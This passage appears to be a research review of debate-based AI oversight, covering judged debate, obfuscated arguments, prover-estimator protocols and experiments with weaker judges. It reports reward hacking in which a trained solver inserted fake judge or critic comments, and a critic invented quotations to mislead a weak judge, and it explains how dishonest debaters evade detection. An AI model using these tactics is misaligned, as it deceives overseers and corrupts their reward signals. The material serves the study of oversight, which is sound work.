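He and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model, or gate, to decide when to reverse the majority. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. They compared the gate with GPT-4o, which read the whole debate before deciding whether to reverse the majority. Flip precision, the share of reversals that are right, must exceed 50% for the group to gain.

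| Rule for split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Flip precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Trained gate | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |

He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor result to blind spots it shares with the debaters. Another possible reason is that it intervened too often. The gate, which they set to act only above a chosen level of confidence, reversed 48 decisions, while GPT-4o reversed 164. GPT-4o might also have been more precise if it had acted only in the clearest cases.

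The gate's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate confidence threshold for each benchmark using the same questions they scored it on. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. All 11 of the gate's reversals on school mathematics were right, compared with 3 of 5 on everyday knowledge, perhaps because a debate exposes a faulty calculation more clearly than a doubtful judgment about common sense.

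Eight of the gate's features were GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. Without them, the gate still made 32 correct reversals and 7 incorrect ones, so it relied mainly on how the agents had behaved. The features it used most were the numbers of endorsements for each side.

Shu argues that interventions after a debate are difficult because the debate has removed the disagreement that would guide them. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because the model was given only questions on which the agents still disagreed. It had to determine which side was right, and its answer was usually wrong when it overruled the majority.

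### Errors that different models share

Agents can also make the same mistake before they communicate, and then the blind round gives no warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using the published answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

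Besides shared training, models can choose the same wrong answer because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mistake in a benchmark's answer key would also make several correct models appear to share an error. Whatever the cause, an unusually high rate of agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models had the same developer. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by 5 to 6 points. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce a group with similar weaknesses.

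Kohli's nine models came from seven families, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, while Kohli estimates that the rate would be about 0.02% if the models' errors were independent. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the one most human raters had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44.

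Mixing model families helped little in Kohli's experiment. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The models in each of the three most similar pairs were from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9.

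Liu found a clearer benefit from using different models instead of repeated answers from one. The last column applies the effective-votes formula to a group of four.

| Source of the answers | Average error correlation | Effective votes among four |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Different models from one family | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |

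Most of the improvement came from using different models, and choosing them from different families added little. Compared with the same number of repeated answers from each model, a mixed panel gained 12 to 17 percentage points in accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, but almost nothing on the 2025 competition or GPQA.

Other mixed panels have done worse than their best member. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found an average error correlation of 0.29 among seven models, lower than in Kohli's or Liu's mixed panels. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, while the best model alone scored 95.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. To find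 out which model is best, however, a user needs questions with known answers, which voting doesn't require.

Shared errors can come from a common convention rather than a gap in knowledge. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which four models from different families gave the same wrong answer. Two had been graded incorrectly. On another, all four models reported an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. On a fourth, all four made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. If these models had exchanged answers, none would have seen a different result that gave it reason to question the assumption.

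## Debate before a weaker judge

Agents in peer debate gain nothing by defending an answer, and they often give it up when their peers disagree. In judged debate, an agent earns a reward only if a judge sides with it, so it has a reason to keep disagreeing and to look for mistakes in the other agent's case. The judge is usually less capable than the debaters. The method is useful if the arguments help the judge reach correct conclusions it could not reach alone.

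### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The game is a way to train an AI agent, which plays against a copy of itself many times and learns which answers and arguments win. After training, users can take the agent's answer at step 2 without a debate. People don't have time to judge every training debate, so a separate model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

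The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. If an opponent can show the judge the flaw in any false answer, false answers lose and training favours honest ones. Irving and colleagues present the claim as a hypothesis to test. One reason they give for doubting it is that a judge may keep a false belief whatever the honest debater says.

Neither agent has to lie in this version, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. Many later experiments instead assign one debater a wrong answer, which lets researchers measure how often the judge accepts it.

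### How a dispute narrows to one step

A debate can be much shorter than a full proof because the debaters discuss only the part they disagree about. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also state how many are in each half of the range. If it correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, it has to claim 11 for the numbers from 51 to 100, where there are only 10.

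The second debater picks that half, and the first has to split it again. The first might place the extra prime in the range 76–100, then in 89–100, 95–100 and 98–100. It then has to name a prime among the last three numbers. If it names 99, the judge can divide by 3 and see that the claim is false. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. About 40 splits would be enough for a range of a trillion numbers.

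This result has a more general version in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. A judge limited to quick calculations can solve only fairly easy problems alone. If one agent proposes solutions, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues prove that with two debaters, many turns and perfect play, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

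In the slow database example, neither agent could concede without losing, so they would probably keep arguing until they reached the question of whether the search spends its time reading or waiting, which the judge could settle from the recorded times. In a peer debate, Agent B might have adopted Agent A's answer after one round, and no one would have checked the recorded times. But in a judged debate, an agent that notices its own mistake halfway through has no incentive to admit it.

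Irving and colleagues tested whether holding debaters to their answers helps the judge, using a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a digit in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Without that commitment, when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was 74.4%. Commitment therefore accounted for about half of the improvement. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but a language model can invent evidence.

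### Obfuscated arguments

The second debater in the prime-counting example wins because it can work out which half contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, which they called obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without finding them, but no publicly known method finds the factors quickly. Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it challenges one at random, the dishonest debater divides that range again, and the problem repeats.

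Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more concerned by debates between people about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves. For every physics question they studied, they thought a dishonest debater could build a false argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

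The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has introduced so many false assumptions that it can support almost anything.

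The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere and that each step has a small chance of containing it. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, valid argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano had already added rules against evasive and ambiguous answers, including a form of cross-examination, but they had no solution to this problem. They concluded that a debate can verify an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. That is possible if the argument is short, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions don't rest on such an argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but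 be unable to write a justification that a layperson could check step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The first agent, the prover, breaks down the problem, and the second, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
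2. The prover divides the question into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the chosen subclaim until a human judge can check it directly.

Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability its new estimates imply. The prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference correctly and loses if it predicted wrongly. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the new estimates.

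Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that one must be false, so it can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. Whichever subclaim the prover pursues is probably true, but then the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, so the prover gains little by pointing this out.

To win, an honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. It must also divide the problem in a stable way, so that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. A division is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

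For example, suppose a conclusion depends on three subclaims, all of them true. If it requires all three, an error in any one overturns it, and ρ is 3. If it requires only any two, overturning it takes two errors, and ρ is 1.5. Scientific conclusions that combine many pieces of evidence are often stable in this sense, but mathematical proofs may not be.

Under these conditions, and on nearly all questions, an honest prover can get an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the number of levels in the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on dishonest provers that requires neither condition. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can limit the prover's expected reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest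 one.

If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even though its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of error. Stability also affects how much training is needed, because the number of debates required for a useful reward signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ. With five levels, ρᵈ is about 8 for the conclusion that needs two of its three subclaims and 243 for the one that needs all three.

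The prover can use only a few subclaims at each step, because the proof's bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantees describe average rewards over many questions, so they don't ensure a correct verdict on any particular one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

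There is little experimental evidence for the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame the training process as well as the model's size. But their model had only about one billion parameters and may have been unable to divide a question into sound subclaims.

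### Experiments with a hidden text

To test judged debate, researchers need questions they know the answers to and debaters with an advantage over the judge. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 often created this advantage by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical design, in which the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, argue for different answers to a question about it, and can show the judge verified quotations from it.

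The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the agent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge that always accepted it would be right 50% of the time.

Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between people helped judges more than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters and found that debate helped both human and AI judges, and helped more when the researchers selected more persuasive arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested questions on which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate on such questions did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could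 even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate also helps less when the judge can read the story. Part of the gain in the hidden-text experiments therefore probably came from the quotations, with which the debaters supplied missing evidence rather than exposing a weakness in an argument the judge had already seen.

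### People and AI models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had set a record for sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

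The study collected 507 judgments from people in five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which matches 38 and then 53 right answers among 92 people. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

These results are weaker evidence for debate than they first appear. The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so it would probably have improved even if people had guessed again. Its final accuracy was not clearly above 50%, and the final gap of nine percentage points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. Another group, which read a debate before a discussion, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. This gain was not significant either after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but it was in the same direction.

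Accuracy after debate was 61.3% for the two groups combined. It was 75.0% among the 28% of judgments in which people reported at least 85% confidence. A program could use reported confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to check.

Discussion among the human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards. Carro and colleagues got a better result by combining the judges' separate verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. The accuracy of this weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

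For AI judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The table shows results for judges with no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

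Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human judges. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed AI judges to begin with either a true or a false general belief about the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but had no significant effect on the other three commercial models.

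The researchers used the same instructions to create panels of AI judges that disagreed. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed sides during discussions that did not require a consensus.

| Panel | Judges in a right minority that gave up the right answer | Judges in a wrong minority that adopted the right answer |
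|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from five models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of the same model, minorities that were right gave in more often than minorities that were wrong corrected themselves, even though the judges in the right minorities had reported more confidence. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, but it was clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

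Carro and colleagues also gave the members of the mixed panels different personas, so it is hard to say why those panels did better. The disagreements were also artificial, so a judge that switched sides may have stopped following an instruction about what to believe without reassessing the evidence.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and no agent had to defend a position it thought was wrong.

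The table compares this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a correct verdict included the judge's own check of the solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
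|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points, but still significant. The changes for the last two pairs could be due to chance.

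Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critics were only about as accurate as the judges working alone, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, so greater general ability was not enough for debate to help.

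The successful critics reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but hardly changed the rate at which judges rejected right ones. Useful objections were specific. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program would fail. Such an objection includes a separating test, because the judge can work out what the program does with that input.

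Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate for the larger Qwen pair, so the critic's benefit was not simply due to more computation.

With only five pairs of models, the critic's advantage is hard to separate from other differences in ability. In a June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, the same researchers say that debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of capability. The two explanations overlap, since a judge must be fairly capable to check an objection.

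### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, but most experiments have only tested whether debate improves a judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test because it rewards debaters for whatever convinces the judge, including misleading arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that earlier attempts had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, but that training models to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories did.

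Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied how debate training affects the debaters' own answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model by rewarding responses that another model, the judge, rates highly. The trained model may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting the judge's mistakes to raise its reward without improving its work.

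The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known right answers only to measure the results.

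In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. Debate was slower to reach its peak, partly because only half the training went into writing solutions.

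Training did not make the critic honest. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

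The researchers also had to limit the length of the critiques. Without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

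Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and the solver nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals.

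Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with a similar design. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, the problems in that study were easier, and its model had nearly mastered them before training, while the problems in their own study left more room for improvement. Neither study isolates the effect of this difference.

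The evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then approximated training by favouring those that scored best with a judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques gave no further measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an untrained critic was no better than no critic.

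One possible explanation is that choosing among a few dozen samples puts much less pressure on the judge than full training does. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns to get around it. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

A critic that can recognise a wrong solution may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with access to the right answers. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

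## Designs that make agents question a claim or name the disputed premise

Critics in judged debate helped most when their objections were specific enough for the judge to check. Several designs are meant to produce such objections by having one agent question another, define an ambiguous term, list the points in dispute, or propose a test that could prove either side wrong.

### Questions that look for contradictions

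*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrows its method from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness to bring out contradictions. One agent, the examinee, makes a factual claim, and another, the examiner, asks questions about it. Both can be the same model with different prompts.

1. **Setup.** The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the examinee answers one at a time.
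2. **Follow-up.** The examiner reads the answers and can ask more questions, for up to five turns.
3. **Decision.** The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. Any other reply counts as a rejection.

In one examination, the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner concluded that the original claim was wrong.

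Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. The table shows the results for ChatGPT examining its own claims. ChatGPT examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two examinations went against it. For the baseline, the researchers only asked ChatGPT whether it was sure.

| Questions | Claims that were right | Wrong claims caught by asking "Are you sure?" | Wrong claims caught by examination | Rejected claims that were wrong (examination) |
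|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts to complete) | 80.9% | 25.2% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 77.2% | 17.9% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions (real user queries) | 53.3% | 29.1% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| PopQA (facts as questions) | 45.6% | 35.7% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

The follow-up questions may have contributed less than they seem to. With GPT-3 on Natural Questions, a score combining the last two measures was 78.0 for three examinations and 68.3 for the version without follow-ups. But the score for a single examination with follow-ups was only 68.5, so repeating the examination may account for most of the difference.

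### Why consistent answers can be wrong

An examiner can catch a false claim only if the examinee's other answers conflict with it. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered some of the examiner's questions wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. These answers are consistent with each other, but they describe a cube. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each.

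The researchers also asked models to invent false answers, such as that a place called Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of the answers it had invented, compared with 76% to 84% of its genuine mistakes. A model that invents a false answer can often give the right one too, so its other answers are likely to contradict the invented one. They may be consistent with a genuine mistake.

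This problem may become more important as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model makes every time from errors that vary between attempts. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but consistent errors were as common or slightly more common. Detectors that look for inconsistency between repeated answers did worse than guessing on the consistent errors. These detectors didn't cross-examine the model, but an examiner faces the same difficulty if the examinee always gives the same wrong answer.

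A second model can help if it doesn't share the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that consistent errors rarely overlap between models. However, *SAC3* (2023), which checks a model's answers against rephrased questions and other models, found that checking with another model worked for questions about prime numbers but failed for those about senators. Kohli's panel of nine models also had substantially correlated errors, so the benefit of a second model seems to depend on the subject.

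### Fixing the meaning of a claim

A debater can avoid contradicting itself by using ambiguous words. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in debates between people about physics. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but that doesn't happen. The dishonest debater could therefore use the first meaning when the honest debater questioned the increase, and the second when the honest debater questioned the spill. With only 250 characters for an argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the switch to the judge.

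The researchers' cross-examination rule works as follows:

- Instead of making an argument, a debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
- A copy of the debater who wrote that text, in the state it was in immediately afterwards, replies in at most 200 characters.
- The debater can ask the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

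The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater has since attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the current dispute. If the copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the conclusion that water spills over. If they say it includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that displacement increases. If their answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge an answer that contradicts the argument.

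In theory, the rule extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. This result assumes that each debater knows everything its opponent knows. In practice, Barnes and colleagues say that the rule seemed promising in several examples, but they give no success rates. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they suggested substitutes, such as returning to an earlier round if an answer was unexpected.

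Language models are easier to copy, because a program can save an agent's context and restart from it. But their output is partly random, which could make the rule unfair to honest agents. If an honest agent misstates its meaning 5% of the time, the chance of at least one misstatement in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The opponent could then show the judge only the misstatement. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this risk.

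### Resolving a disagreement without a winner

Cross-examination still leaves the debaters competing to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead allow two advisers to change their answers as they look for the crux of their disagreement. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Each adviser reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every conflict, including different numbers and unstated assumptions, and says which side has the stronger argument on each.
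2. Each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then rewrites its reasoning and reports its confidence.
3. The advisers repeat these steps until they agree or have had five turns.
4. A weaker judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions on more than 100 subjects). The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the average accuracy for two pairs of advisers.

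| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Advisers argue separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one adviser was initially right, so choosing an adviser at random would give 50%. Standard debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did better, but a user who knew which adviser was stronger would have scored slightly higher overall by always following it. Disagreement resolution beat the stronger adviser only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

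A second analysis removed the stronger adviser's advantage by using questions that each adviser answered correctly about half the time. Disagreement resolution then reached the right answer 60% to 77% of the time on GPQA and SuperGPQA, depending on the advisers and judge, so the advisers could often tell which answer was better. But on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 34% to 52%, no better than always following either adviser.

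When the advisers agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, even though its instructions told it to reject an answer if the reasoning was unsound. The judge's accuracy therefore shows how often the advisers settled on a wrong answer. Across all questions, this happened in about 35% to 37% of cases. The rate was about 40% for GPT-4o and Claude and about 28% to 32% for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. One of the advisers had started with the right answer in every case, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both had started with wrong ones.

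Jiang and colleagues also counted how often each adviser kept or changed its answer. The table shows the chance that an adviser changed its answer in a turn, calculated from those counts.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so listing the conflicts didn't make it selective about which answers to change. Kimi K2 was much better at keeping right answers. The advisers revise at the same time, so if each adopts the other's answer, they still disagree. This may help explain why GPT-4o and Claude took longer to agree.

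The researchers attribute successful exchanges partly to well-calibrated confidence, meaning that advisers are more confident when they are more likely to be right, but their measurements don't show this clearly. They converted high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then measured the squared error. An adviser that always reported high confidence would have an error of (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.06 when right and 0.75² ≈ 0.56 when wrong. The actual errors were 0.07 to 0.14 when advisers moved to or kept a right answer, and 0.41 to 0.55 when they moved to or kept a wrong one. The advisers therefore seem to have been confident most of the time, whether or not they were right.

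The protocol also assumes that both advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. A dishonest adviser that never changed its answer could easily persuade one that usually gives way, and a judge that accepts nearly every agreement wouldn't prevent this. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine both their protocol and standard debate.

A more capable judge may benefit more from seeing the disagreement. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The experiment also has no comparison with ordinary peer debate between the same advisers, so the advantage over standard debate might come from letting the advisers change their answers rather than from listing conflicts.

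### Tests that either side could fail

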